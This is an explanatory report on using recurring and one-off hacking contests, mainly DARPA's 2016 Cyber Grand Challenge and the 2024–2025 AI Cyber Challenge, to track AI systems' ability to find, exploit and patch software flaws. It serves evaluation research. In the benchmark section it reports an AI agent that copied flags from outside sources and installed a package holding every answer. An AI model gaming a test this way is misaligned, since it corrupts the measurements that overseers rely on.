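# Recurring and one-off hacking contests as instruments for tracking dangerous AI capabilities

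## What hacking contests are and what it takes to measure a trend

In hacking contests, people or machines compete to break into or protect computer systems that the organisers have prepared. Students and professionals have taken part in them for more than twenty years. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, staged the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which every player was a machine. Since then, governments, universities and companies have opened many more contests to automatic systems. The resulting ten years of scores are evidence of how fast AI systems are getting better at breaking into software, a question that worries governments and AI developers, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the contests work.

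### From flaw to repair

Suppose a program asks visitors for a user name. It sets aside eight bytes of memory for the name, one for each character, and uses the ninth byte to record whether the visitor is an administrator, where zero means no and anything else means yes. The program copies in whatever the visitor types without checking the length. If a visitor types nine characters, the last one overwrites the ninth byte, and the program then treats that visitor as an administrator.

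The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. The nine-character name is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as access or data. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability while keeping the software working. Here the programmer would add a line that refuses names that are too long. Refusing every name would also stop the attack, but it would make the program useless, and refusing only names of exactly nine characters would still let an attacker in with a ten-character name.

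Programmers call this kind of flaw a buffer overflow. In their *Secure by Design Alert*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI report that attackers still frequently use buffer overflows to get into an organisation's network and then move through the rest of it. They class them as "unforgivable defects" because the means of preventing them are well known.

*Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a study of China's hacking contests, groups the discovery, exploitation and patching of flaws as the "vulnerability lifecycle". Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, which attackers then exploit and defenders patch. All three steps can take skilled people a long time, and companies cut the search short because it is expensive. A machine that did all three would let defenders patch flaws as quickly as they found them, and would let attackers build exploits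 just as fast. Because the steps use similar techniques, a contest that a government holds to improve defence also produces evidence about attack.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that AI systems were finding flaws faster than companies and governments could fix them. A run of outages at large organisations that month suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves maintainers less time to release a patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports, based on disclosure and exploitation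 statistics, that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But such counts rise when more people search for and report flaws, as well as when the tools improve, whereas a contest at least gives all its entrants the same problems and the same time limit.

### Three formats

Most hacking contests are capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which solving a task reveals a secret text, the flag, that earns points. *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026) looks back on twenty years of the Berlin university team ENOFLAG and describes the two common versions of CTF.

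In the Jeopardy format, the organisers publish separate puzzles, sorted into categories such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each category has at least five puzzles of rising difficulty, and teams usually get 24 to 48 hours. A puzzle is either solved or not. The format suits AI agents because a team can give an agent the description, the files and the server address and leave it to work.

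In the attack and defence format, teams attack each other directly. Each team receives an identical virtual machine running around eight flawed services, and must patch its own copy without breaking it while exploiting the same flaws on everyone else's. The organisers place new flags in every round, so teams must automate their exploits and run them repeatedly against all opponents, typically for about eight hours. Points depend on the flags a team steals and on whether its own services stay up. The same exploit earns more against opponents who are slow to patch, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

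The third format is a contest between cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), fully automatic systems that find and repair vulnerabilities and in some contests exploit them. All the human work happens before the contest starts. The Cyber Grand Challenge was an attack-and-defence contest between such systems. Cary describes seven racks of servers on a stage in Las Vegas, with their builders watching the scoreboard change after every five-minute round and unable to intervene. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the systems did not attack each other. They searched real open-source programs and submitted inputs that triggered a flaw, along with patches. Most of the flaws that counted were synthetic vulnerabilities, which the organisers had planted in the code. The systems also found some zero-days, real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers did not know of at the time.

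### Once, in rounds, or every year

DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge once and, according to Cary, never planned a second. A "grand challenge" is meant to spur invention and find the best technology at one moment. It yields a single data point, which is not enough to measure a trend.

AIxCC had a semifinal in 2024 and a final in 2025, which gives two data points, but the organisers rebuilt the contest in between. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the programme, explains that systems in the semifinal had to supply their own proof that a flaw existed, which put those that were good at patching but weak at discovery at a disadvantage. The final tested each patch against the proofs of all teams. The winning team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), notes that the two formats "differed substantially". The field had also shrunk from 42 teams to the best seven, so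 the average entrant would have been stronger in the final even if nobody had improved.

Yearly contests offer many more data points, but each edition can differ from the last. Carnegie Mellon University has run picoCTF, a contest aimed at students, since 2013. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that picoCTF lasted fourteen days up to 2024 and ten days in 2025 and 2026. It also warns that one of its score measures for 2022 cannot be compared with other years because the set of tasks was larger. The organisers of the LLM CTF Attack Competition, a contest in automated solving at the student-run security event CSAW, write in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) that they refine their 100-point scoring scheme every year. Over three years they have also varied how much the AI may do without a human.

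A year is also a long gap in this field, and the date of a contest can determine its result. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a 2026 appeal from the security firm OtterSec, Debono complains of spending months on a new task that a model released the day before the contest solved on its first attempt. If the organisers had held the contest a week earlier, they would have recorded a lower score for AI, and nobody would have known that the date made the difference.

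### What a score is made of

Four things go into a contest score S: the ability of the systems (A), the difficulty of the tasks (D), the effort and money of the entrants (E) and the rules (R). In shorthand,

S = f(A, D, E, R).

Organisers publish S, but people who track dangerous capabilities want the change in A. They can infer it from the change in S only if D, E and R stayed the same between editions, or if someone has measured how they changed and corrected for it. That correction calls for the statistical methods that testing bodies use to link exams from different years.

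A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks can change a system's score even when its ability stays the same. Suppose a system solves nine in ten easy tasks and two in ten hard ones. In a contest with ten of each, it would solve 11 of the 20 on average. If the organisers set five easy tasks and fifteen hard ones the next year, the same system would solve seven or eight on average, about a third fewer.

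The AI developer Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven hacking contests during 2025. In March, Claude solved 32 of 41 tasks at picoCTF and 19 of 20 at a contest that the training company Hack The Box ran for AI and human teams. In April, it solved no tasks at PlaidCTF or the qualifier for DEF CON CTF, two of the hardest events of the year. A plot of these four results by date would show a steep drop, but the April contests were harder, so the drop isn't evidence that Claude became less capable.

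A task's difficulty also depends on who attempts it and with what tools. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, ran an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that same Hack The Box contest, where it too solved 19 of 20 tasks. The following week they ran a Claude Code agent in another contest, and it solved 5 of 62. About two thirds of the new tasks required the agent to interact with outside machines, and its scaffold (the tools, prompts and control code that let an AI model act on a task) was not designed for that.

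Entrants' effort, including their work on scaffolds, can raise a score a lot even when the model stays the same. Getting an AI system to perform as well as it can on a task is known as elicitation. Petrov and Volkov describe a set of CTF tasks on which the first published results reached about 40%, and five weeks of elicitation took GPT-4o to 92%. Spending more money can also raise a score, at least when it buys more attempts. Debono thinks that a Jeopardy leaderboard "increasingly measures token budget rather than skill", tokens being the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking the seven teams in the AIxCC final by their spending on language models gave almost the same order as ranking them by score. This is weaker evidence than it seems that spending raises scores, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring.

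Many contests break ties by speed, so a late start can lower a team's rank. Anthropic says the researcher running Claude at the Hack The Box event started it 32 minutes late because of an apartment move. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic estimates it would have finished 22nd if it had started on time.

Several components often change at once. At Hack The Box's yearly contest for company teams, the median solve time fell from 26 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. This drop can't be confidently credited to AI. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the number and mix of tasks, the entrants, their preparation and their tools all changed over those two years, and that the data can't separate these causes.

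Two problems would remain even if the organisers froze everything. One is saturation, when the best entrants solve everything and the score no longer separates them. The AI and human contest of March 2025 came close, with two teams each solving 19 of 20 tasks although one had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and the other 17. The other problem is breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high score in AIxCC shows that a system had abilities to match, but that a low score might mean weak ability, an outage or a strategic choice, and they could not tell which. A poor contest result is therefore never good evidence that AI systems lack a dangerous capability.

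### Why use contests at all

An alternative to a contest is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that researchers can run on any model at any time. Its difficulty stays constant, unlike that of contests, but its answers leak. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) gave an agent web search and tested it on a public collection of old CTF tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 63 attempts to copy a flag from an outside source. In one case the agent installed a software package that held every answer in the collection.

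Live contests use new tasks, and they are frequent. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online events in the first eight months of 2025. Their agents, running on models that are now old, solved 14.4% of the tasks in the public collection and 6.3% of those in five live contests. Leaked answers may not explain the whole gap, since the live tasks could have been harder. When the researchers told the agents to ignore anything they remembered about the old tasks, the average on the collection fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which suggests memory explains part of the gap.

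Contests also have human opponents, so a minister can see how an AI compares with people instead of having to interpret an abstract percentage. But the ranking depends on which teams are counted. At Cyber Apocalypse, the second contest that Petrov and Volkov used, the best AI agent finished 859th, which is around the top 10% of the 8,129 human teams that registered but only the top 21% of those that solved anything. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest had AI agents of their own, so "better than most human teams" no longer means what it did in early 2025.

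Contests also pay outsiders to try their ideas, whereas a laboratory testing its own model may stop when its own ideas run out. Petrov and Volkov chose tasks for the March 2025 event so that their existing agent would solve about half. It solved 14 of 20, and three outside teams solved 19, for a total prize pool of $7,500. The short deadline also helps. Anthropic values contests partly because a few days is too little time to improve a model, which forces "an honest snapshot" of what it can do.

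Finally, contests publish their results, or at least the ranking. Petrov and Volkov released their performance data, and DARPA required the AIxCC finalists to publish their systems' source code. Ordinary contests make less information public. Players used to post write-ups explaining how they had solved each task, but Schneider and colleagues found that this has become less common. Players posted eleven on the main public site for the 2019 edition of ENOFLAG's own contest, and one for the 2025 edition. Without a write-up, an outsider who sees an AI team in third place cannot learn which model it used, how much it spent or how often a human stepped in.

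## A contest held once: DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

The Cyber Grand Challenge left a fuller record than most hacking contests. DARPA (2016) released all the code the machines produced in the final, anyone can download the scores of every round, and organisers and entrants have written frankly about what went wrong. The record is good evidence that machines could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help in 2016, but much weaker evidence of how well they did it, because a machine could score well by doing nothing.

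### Seven machines and a simplified operating system

More than 100 teams registered after DARPA launched the contest in 2013, and 28 took part in a qualifying round in June 2015. Their systems had 24 hours to work through 131 programs they had never seen, and an input that crashed a program counted as proof of a flaw. Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that then ran the yearly CTF at the DEF CON hacker conference, reports that the teams together found flaws in more than 99 of the programs. Seven teams went on to the final.

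The finalists had put in very different amounts of work. Shellphish, a group of hackers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, threw together its qualifying system in two and a half weeks and built its finalist, Mechanical Phish, in just over three months, using about three person-years of labour (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*). The team behind the winner, Mayhem, gave the contest around 80% of its time for two years, according to one of its builders in Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from the winning company, ForAllSecure.

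The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as sending data or reserving memory. DECREE had seven of these calls, while Linux has more than 300. A system that analyses programs needs a model of what each call does, so having only seven spared the teams a great deal of tedious work. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) thought that DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day. The use of DECREE also means that the results apply to small programs in an artificial setting.

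Most finalists combined two older techniques. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in an equation, and calculates which value would take the program down a given path. If a program continues only when the input starts with a particular eight-character code, a fuzzer will almost never guess the code, but symbolic execution can work it out. Symbolic execution is slow, so teams saved it for places where the fuzzer got stuck. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. Brumley led the company that built Mayhem. Cary points out that none of the finalists used machine learning.

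The final took place on 4 August 2016 and lasted a little over nine hours, divided into 96 rounds. The organisers used 82 programs, with about 15 in play at a time. In each round a system could send exploits against its six rivals' copies of a program and replace its own copy with a patched one. An exploit had to take control of the program or read secret data from its memory, as crashing it was no longer enough.

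### How the scoring worked

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring system that they designed. For each program in each round, a system received

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program's functions or, beyond a small allowance, made it slower or larger. The security score was 2 if no rival exploited the system's copy of the program in that round and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the system exploited.

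Suppose a system's patch reduces its availability by a tenth, no rival exploits it, and its own exploit works against two of the six rivals. It scores 100 × 0.9 × 2 × (1 + 2/6) = 240. A system that leaves the program untouched and attacks nobody scores 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 if no rival has an exploit, and 100 if one does. The maximum score is 400.

Installing a patch took a program out of service for one round, and the system scored zero on it for that round. If a rival was exploiting the program in every round, a perfect patch lost the system 100 points once and then gained it 100 points a round, which quickly made up the loss. If no rival had an exploit, the same patch lost 200 points and gained nothing. The finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, so the best defence for the other 62 was to leave them unpatched.

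The qualifying round did not have this loophole, because the organisers ran their own exploits against every entry and a system that returned the flawed program unchanged scored zero. The organisers dropped these exploits for the final because they expected them to fail once teams started replacing programs. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the exploits might have better shown how well the machines could patch.

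The change also makes the two events hard to compare. The entrants found flaws in about three quarters of the programs in 2015 and exploited about a quarter of them in 2016, after another year of development. The second event required working exploits, whereas the first accepted crashes, and it had a quarter as many teams, so the lower share doesn't show that the machines had become worse.

### What the scores measured

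The blogger fuzzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the published data to work out what an idle system would have scored.

| System | Final score | Difference from an idle system |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Idle system (hypothetical) | 258,500 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
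| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

A system that did nothing would have outscored five of the seven finalists and taken third place, which paid $750,000. This calculation assumes that an exploit that worked on any rival in a given round would also have worked on the idle system. That could overstate the idle system's score, since some exploits may have failed only because every rival had already patched. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues made a harsher assumption, that once an exploit appeared, it would succeed against the idle system in every later round. Under that assumption, the idle system would still have placed third, with 255,678 points.

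Mayhem spent much of the day close to idle. By fuzzyll's round-by-round figures, it was about 11,900 points ahead of an idle system after the first 38 rounds and did not extend that lead in the remaining 58. According to DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), kept by the referees, Mayhem's builders reported a problem in round 67. The referees found that Mayhem was sending exploits for programs no longer in play, including one withdrawn 17 rounds earlier. They paused the game, found no fault in their own equipment, and offered a restart, but the teams voted against it. Mayhem's builders suspect that a slow database had created a growing backlog. They thought they had lost until they worked out how many points a stalled machine still earned.

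Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs, more than any other system, but came third. The next best system exploited 11. A few hours before the start, Mechanical Phish's builders had decided to install every patch as soon as it was ready. When they replayed the game afterwards, holding back each patch until Mechanical Phish had its own exploit for that program, it scored 271,506 points, enough for first place. The ranking therefore depended heavily on a guess about how often rivals would attack, which has little to do with skill at finding flaws.

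Some teams also exploited how DARPA measured patches. DARPA wanted precise repairs, so it penalised patches that used extra memory or processing time. Because the programs were so small, the organisers had padded each one with a PDF document and code that read through it. Teams discovered that they could delete the padding and use the freed memory and processing time for general-purpose defences, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

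### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem won $2 million, and the DEF CON organisers invited it to play in their own CTF, which began the next day and ran for about 48 hours. Mike Walker, who managed the programme for DARPA, said beforehand that any result other than last place would be shocking.

Mayhem came last, behind all 14 human teams, with 72,047 points (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016). The team above it scored 73,368, and the winners, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, scored 113,555. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The organisers modelled their contest on DARPA's, and if an idle team could collect points in their contest too, Mayhem's 63% of the winning score exaggerates how close it came.

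Technical faults held Mayhem back at DEF CON. To keep the details of its game servers secret, DARPA had the DEF CON organisers build a separate version. Mayhem's builders say in Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that nobody had a proper chance to test Mayhem on it. Both contests gave teams a record of the network traffic reaching their programs, from which they could copy rivals' exploits, but the DEF CON version swapped the sender and receiver. Human players noticed the mistake and mentally corrected for it, while Mayhem could not interpret the data. Alex Rebert, the team's captain, spent much of one night writing a correction, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes.

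Mayhem had other advantages. The organisers had rebuilt their contest around DECREE, which Mayhem's builders had worked with for two years and most human players had to learn. They also relaxed the rules to let people help run Mayhem, and Rebert's repair was the kind of human help that DARPA had banned. But the tasks were harder than those in DARPA's final. One builder recalls about a dozen very difficult programs, whereas DARPA's final had used many more, mostly of easy or medium difficulty.

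Mayhem's last-place finish is therefore an unreliable result. It finished 1,321 points behind the next team and might have passed several teams without the faults. Swapped labels are less likely to explain the gap of more than 41,000 points to PPP, so it seems safe to say that the best humans were well ahead of the best machine, though how far ahead is unknown. A player who worked on both Mayhem and PPP said years later that he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

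The machines did better than people at some tasks. PPP's players had found a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero into the wrong place in memory, but they thought it too awkward to exploit. Mayhem then used it against them. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches. Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests, had Mechanical Phish play alongside its people and use their interactions with a program as starting points for its own search. The machine produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found, and the team came tenth of 15. Rebert asked whether such partnerships do well because of the people or because of the system. It is impossible to tell from a score alone, and the same problem has recurred in every contest where people now work with AI agents.

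### Why DARPA stopped at one

In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker says the primary goal was "clear proof of principle" and compares the event with the Wright brothers' short first flight. DARPA's next grand challenge was about sharing radio frequencies. According to Cary, the agency continued the hacking research in separate programmes, including Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), Assured Micropatching, and Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), in which people and machines look for flaws together.

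One contest is enough for a proof of principle. The Cyber Grand Challenge showed in August 2016 that a machine could take an unfamiliar program, find a flaw, exploit it and repair it without human help, at least when the program was small. Until then, a sceptic could reasonably doubt this. The DEF CON match also gave a rough idea of how far machines were from the best humans.

DARPA's races for self-driving cars show that a single result can be a misleading guide to the rate of progress. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle finished the course. A year later a car called Stanley won the second race, and in 2007 the agency moved the contest to a mock city. Had DARPA stopped in 2004, nobody could have told from the result that success was a year away. The 2016 hacking scores were likewise as consistent with machines overtaking humans by 2018 as with machines making no progress for a decade.

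A second Cyber Grand Challenge in 2017 or 2018 would have helped less than one might expect. Price and colleagues drew several lessons from the first, including that organisers should tell teams exactly how they measure performance and should avoid using elapsed time as a measure. Any sensible organiser would have changed the scoring in response. Comparing the new totals with the old ones would then have been of little use unless someone had also run the 2016 systems under the new rules. DARPA had published enough to keep that possible, and researchers have since reused the 2016 programs as test material.

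Even a good series of results from those years would have been a poor guide to the 2020s, because it would have tracked improvements in fuzzing and symbolic execution, while the later jump in ability came from language models.

### The forecasts of 2016 and the tools of 2021

Walker told the audience that the machines worked only on a very simple research system and that a huge amount of engineering remained, according to the Department of Defense's news report *DARPA*. But he also asked them to imagine the system guarding their business texting them that it had found a new flaw in their document reader and written a patch by itself. "It's coming," he said. Brumley expected the prize money to help bring Mayhem to consumers in the near future, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*. Legitimate Business Syndicate predicted that such systems would drastically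 change how people play CTFs.

By 2020 Mayhem was a commercial product. Wired's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* reports that the internet company Cloudflare had made it a standard security tool, and that the Pentagon had awarded ForAllSecure $45 million to spread its use across the US military. It still could not replace human bug finders. Cary reported in 2021 that organisations used the technology piecemeal, mainly to find flaws. They did not trust it to patch software automatically, and people still built exploits mostly by hand.

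The optimists of 2016 were thus right about finding flaws but too hopeful about repairing them, at least over five years. They had seen one machine do both jobs in a contest, where a bad patch lost a few hundred points. In a bank or a hospital, a bad patch can stop the whole organisation's work, and a contest on toy programs could not show how much more reliable the machines would have to become for use there. Walker sensibly put no date on his prediction, since he had no data from which to calculate one.

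DARPA was not necessarily wrong to stop. DARPA's *CGC*, the programme's official page, lists a lasting research community and a public recording of the contest among the hoped-for benefits, and does not mention tracking progress. The contest did well by that standard. It helped launch a few companies, and other competitors sold their systems to security firms. Shellphish published Mechanical Phish in full. Under the pressure of the contest, the group also turned angr, its program-analysis toolkit, from fragile research code into a tool that laboratories and companies around the world could use. A second edition would have required several million dollars more in prizes and another year or two of many specialists' time, and it might have produced less that was new.

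Cary still thinks the decision had a drawback, because once DARPA had split the work into separate programmes, American researchers had less public incentive to build complete systems and no event to gather around. China went on to hold a series of contests on the same model. DARPA did not hold another public contest of this kind for automatic systems until 2024, by which time most of the systems relied on language models.

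## A contest held in two rounds: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2024 and 2025

In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in August 2024, the entrants' systems found 37% of the flaws the organisers had planted. In the final a year later, they found 86%. A good part of the rise could have come from changes DARPA made to the tasks, rules and budgets between the rounds, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presents the rise as proof that the technology had advanced significantly.

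DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their AI models, and Microsoft donated cloud computing credits. DARPA scheduled the final's scored round for late June 2025 and announced the winners on 8 August.

### Tasks and scoring in the final

Seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks, which the organisers built from 24 open-source C and Java projects and planted with 63 flaws. The projects ranged in size from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million, the largest being the network analysis program Wireshark. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that an AI model could not reproduce the answers from its training data.

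Sixteen of the tasks were full scans, in which a system received a whole project and had 12 hours to search it. The other 32 were delta scans, in which it also received a recent change to the project and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Eight tasks contained no planted flaws and served only as a search for real ones.

Each task came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds an input to some part of the project. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that reliably crashed the project through a harness. It did not have to take control of the program or steal data, as systems had to do in the 2016 final. AIxCC therefore tested whether systems could find flaws, the first step of an attack, and repair them, but not whether they could build exploits.

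DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to score.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment of a report | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | −7 to +7 |

The reports were 13 short descriptions of possible flaws, five of them false. A system earned points by correctly judging whether a report was true. A bundle linked a proof, a patch and a report for the same flaw. Correct links earned points, but a single wrong link turned the whole reward into a penalty of the same size.

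Proofs, patches and assessments lost value with time. DARPA multiplied their full value by

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time),

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. It then multiplied the total for each task by

accuracy = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. This forgives occasional mistakes and punishes guessing. With 90% correct, a system loses almost nothing, with 50% it loses 6%, and with 40% it loses 13%.

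Suppose a system submits proof of a flaw three hours into a 12-hour task. The time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, so the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. Three hours later, the system submits a patch, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Correctly linking the proof and the patch earns half their sum, about 3.1 points, for a total of about 9.4. If the system also made three wrong submissions, only three of its six submissions would be correct, and its score would fall to about 8.8.

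DARPA had closed the loophole of 2016, so an idle system would have scored zero. But the points strongly favoured repair. A system could earn at most 12 points for a flaw without a report, and only two of them were for the proof. The final score is thus a poor guide to how well a system finds flaws, the ability that matters most to people worried about attacks.

### The arithmetic behind 37% and 86%

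DARPA (2024) reported that the systems in the semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. Carney, who managed the programme for DARPA, put the total number planted in that round at 59 in the prize ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws and patched 43.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
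| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

DARPA's announcement says that the finalists "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified", up from 25% in the semifinal, but both figures are shares of all the planted flaws. The wording therefore overstates how much the systems improved at repairing the flaws they found. Almost all the increase in patches came from finding more flaws. Among the flaws found, the patched share rose only from 68% to 80%, and three more patches in the semifinal would have eliminated the difference.

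DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws, of which the competing systems found 77% and patched 61%. It later corrected the total to 63, but the ACTION AI Institute, whose research one of the finalists drew on, still gives the old figure of 77%. DARPA did not explain the recount, but its rules made one possible. The organisers decided what counted as a separate flaw only after the round, by grouping the crashes and seeing which patches stopped them. Such grouping involves judgement. Five of the 63 flaws are the same mistake at different lines of one function in shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship. If the organisers had counted them as one, the total would have been 59.

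The percentages also pool all the entrants, so a flaw counts as found if any system found it. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's project, reports that its system found 28 flaws in the final, six of them real rather than planted. The other 22 are 35% of those planted. A middling finalist thus found about the same share by itself as all the semifinal's entrants had found together. This comparison avoids pooling the finalists' results, but it still assumes that the two sets of flaws were about equally hard to find.

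DARPA's cost figure of about $152 per competition task needs similar care. Carney's slides describe it as the cost per success, where a success is any proof, patch, assessment or bundle. The teams spent a total of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. The seven systems could not have achieved that many without repeating themselves, so the count seems to include duplicates. One system generated over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the spending by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 each, although that money also paid for the patches and for seven systems searching the same code.

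### What DARPA changed between the rounds

The table lists the main changes and a judgement of how each would have affected the share of flaws found if the systems had stayed the same.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 | Likely effect on share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems pooled | About 40 | 7 | Lower |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 24 | Unclear |
| Time per task | 4 hours | 6 or 12 hours | Higher |
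| Budget for AI models | $100 per task | $50,000, or about $940 per task | Higher |
| Computing | Three fixed machines | $85,000 of cloud computing | Higher |
| Needed to prove a flaw | Crashing input, type of error and the change that caused it | Crashing input | Higher |
| Full practice rounds | None | 3 | Higher |

The semifinal's time limit and AI budget come from *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, the security company that came second. Sources disagree slightly on the number of semifinal entrants. Zhang and colleagues give 42 teams, Trail of Bits (2024) gives 39, and DARPA says it received nearly 40 systems.

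Fewer entrants should have lowered the pooled share, because each extra system is another chance to find a flaw. The effect was probably small, since DARPA had dropped the weakest systems. The other changes mostly made it easier for teams to score. Teams didn't use all the extra money, and five of the seven spent less than a quarter of their budget for AI models, but the extra time was available to everyone.

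The change in what counted as a proof may have mattered as much as the extra resources. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a system to name the edit in the project's history that had introduced the flaw and the error detector that would catch the crash. A system that crashed the program without identifying the cause scored nothing. Submitting the same flaw twice counted as an error in the semifinal. In the final, a duplicate proof did not reduce a system's accuracy, but it could still lower the score, because DARPA scored only the latest version and proofs lost value with time. A cautious system therefore had more reason to withhold submissions in 2024.

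Under the new patching rules, systems no longer needed their own proof of a flaw to patch it, but each patch was tested against every team's proofs, which made it harder to pass with a partial repair.

The rules could also have produced the improvement in speed. Carney reports that the average time to patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. In the semifinal, speed earned no extra points and counted only as the last of several tie-breakers. In the final, patches lost value the later teams submitted them, up to half by the deadline. Some of the drop could therefore come from teams submitting patches as soon as they had them.

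The semifinal and final had no planted flaws in common, so there is no direct way to compare their difficulty. The semifinal used the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, the database SQLite, and two Java projects, Jenkins and Apache Tika. DARPA had told the teams to expect Linux and Jenkins but kept the final's projects secret, which should have made the final harder. But the organisers built the final on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source projects with fuzzers. Standard tools already work with OSS-Fuzz, so the teams' systems needed less special preparation.

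The AI models also changed between rounds. DARPA restricted the semifinal to a list of commercial models. In the final, teams used newer ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and could also train their own. Better models are part of the ability that people want to track, so they don't distort the comparison the way longer time limits do. But each finalist also received $2 million after the semifinal and had a year to rebuild its system. The two results therefore cannot show how much of any real improvement came from the models and how much from the engineering around them.

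### How hard the final's flaws were

Zhang and colleagues later tested simple tools on the final's 63 planted flaws. They first ran an ordinary fuzzer without a language model, using many parallel copies that shared their results. It found 34 of the flaws, or 54%.

They ran the fuzzer under better conditions than the contest offered. They ran it only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, gave it 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs found it. A system in the contest had to divide its effort among as many as 55 harnesses in one project without knowing which could reach a flaw. A simple fuzzing system would therefore probably have found less than 54% in the final.

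Even so, the fuzzing result casts doubt on the headline trend. Fuzzing was already one of the two main techniques in 2016. If a fuzzer alone could find about half of the final's flaws, while some 40 teams with language models had found only 37% of the semifinal's, then the final's flaws were easier, the semifinal's conditions kept good systems from scoring, or both. Zhang and colleagues did not run the fuzzer on the semifinal's flaws, which would have helped separate these explanations by providing a fixed reference for comparing the two rounds.

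The final's result also depended heavily on the kinds of flaw the organisers chose. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often reach the flawed code only when given an input with a valid structure, such as a well-formed document. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find, including most of those in Wireshark, because they wanted to test patching there. With more Java flaws and fewer easy ones in C, the same seven systems might have scored well below 86%.

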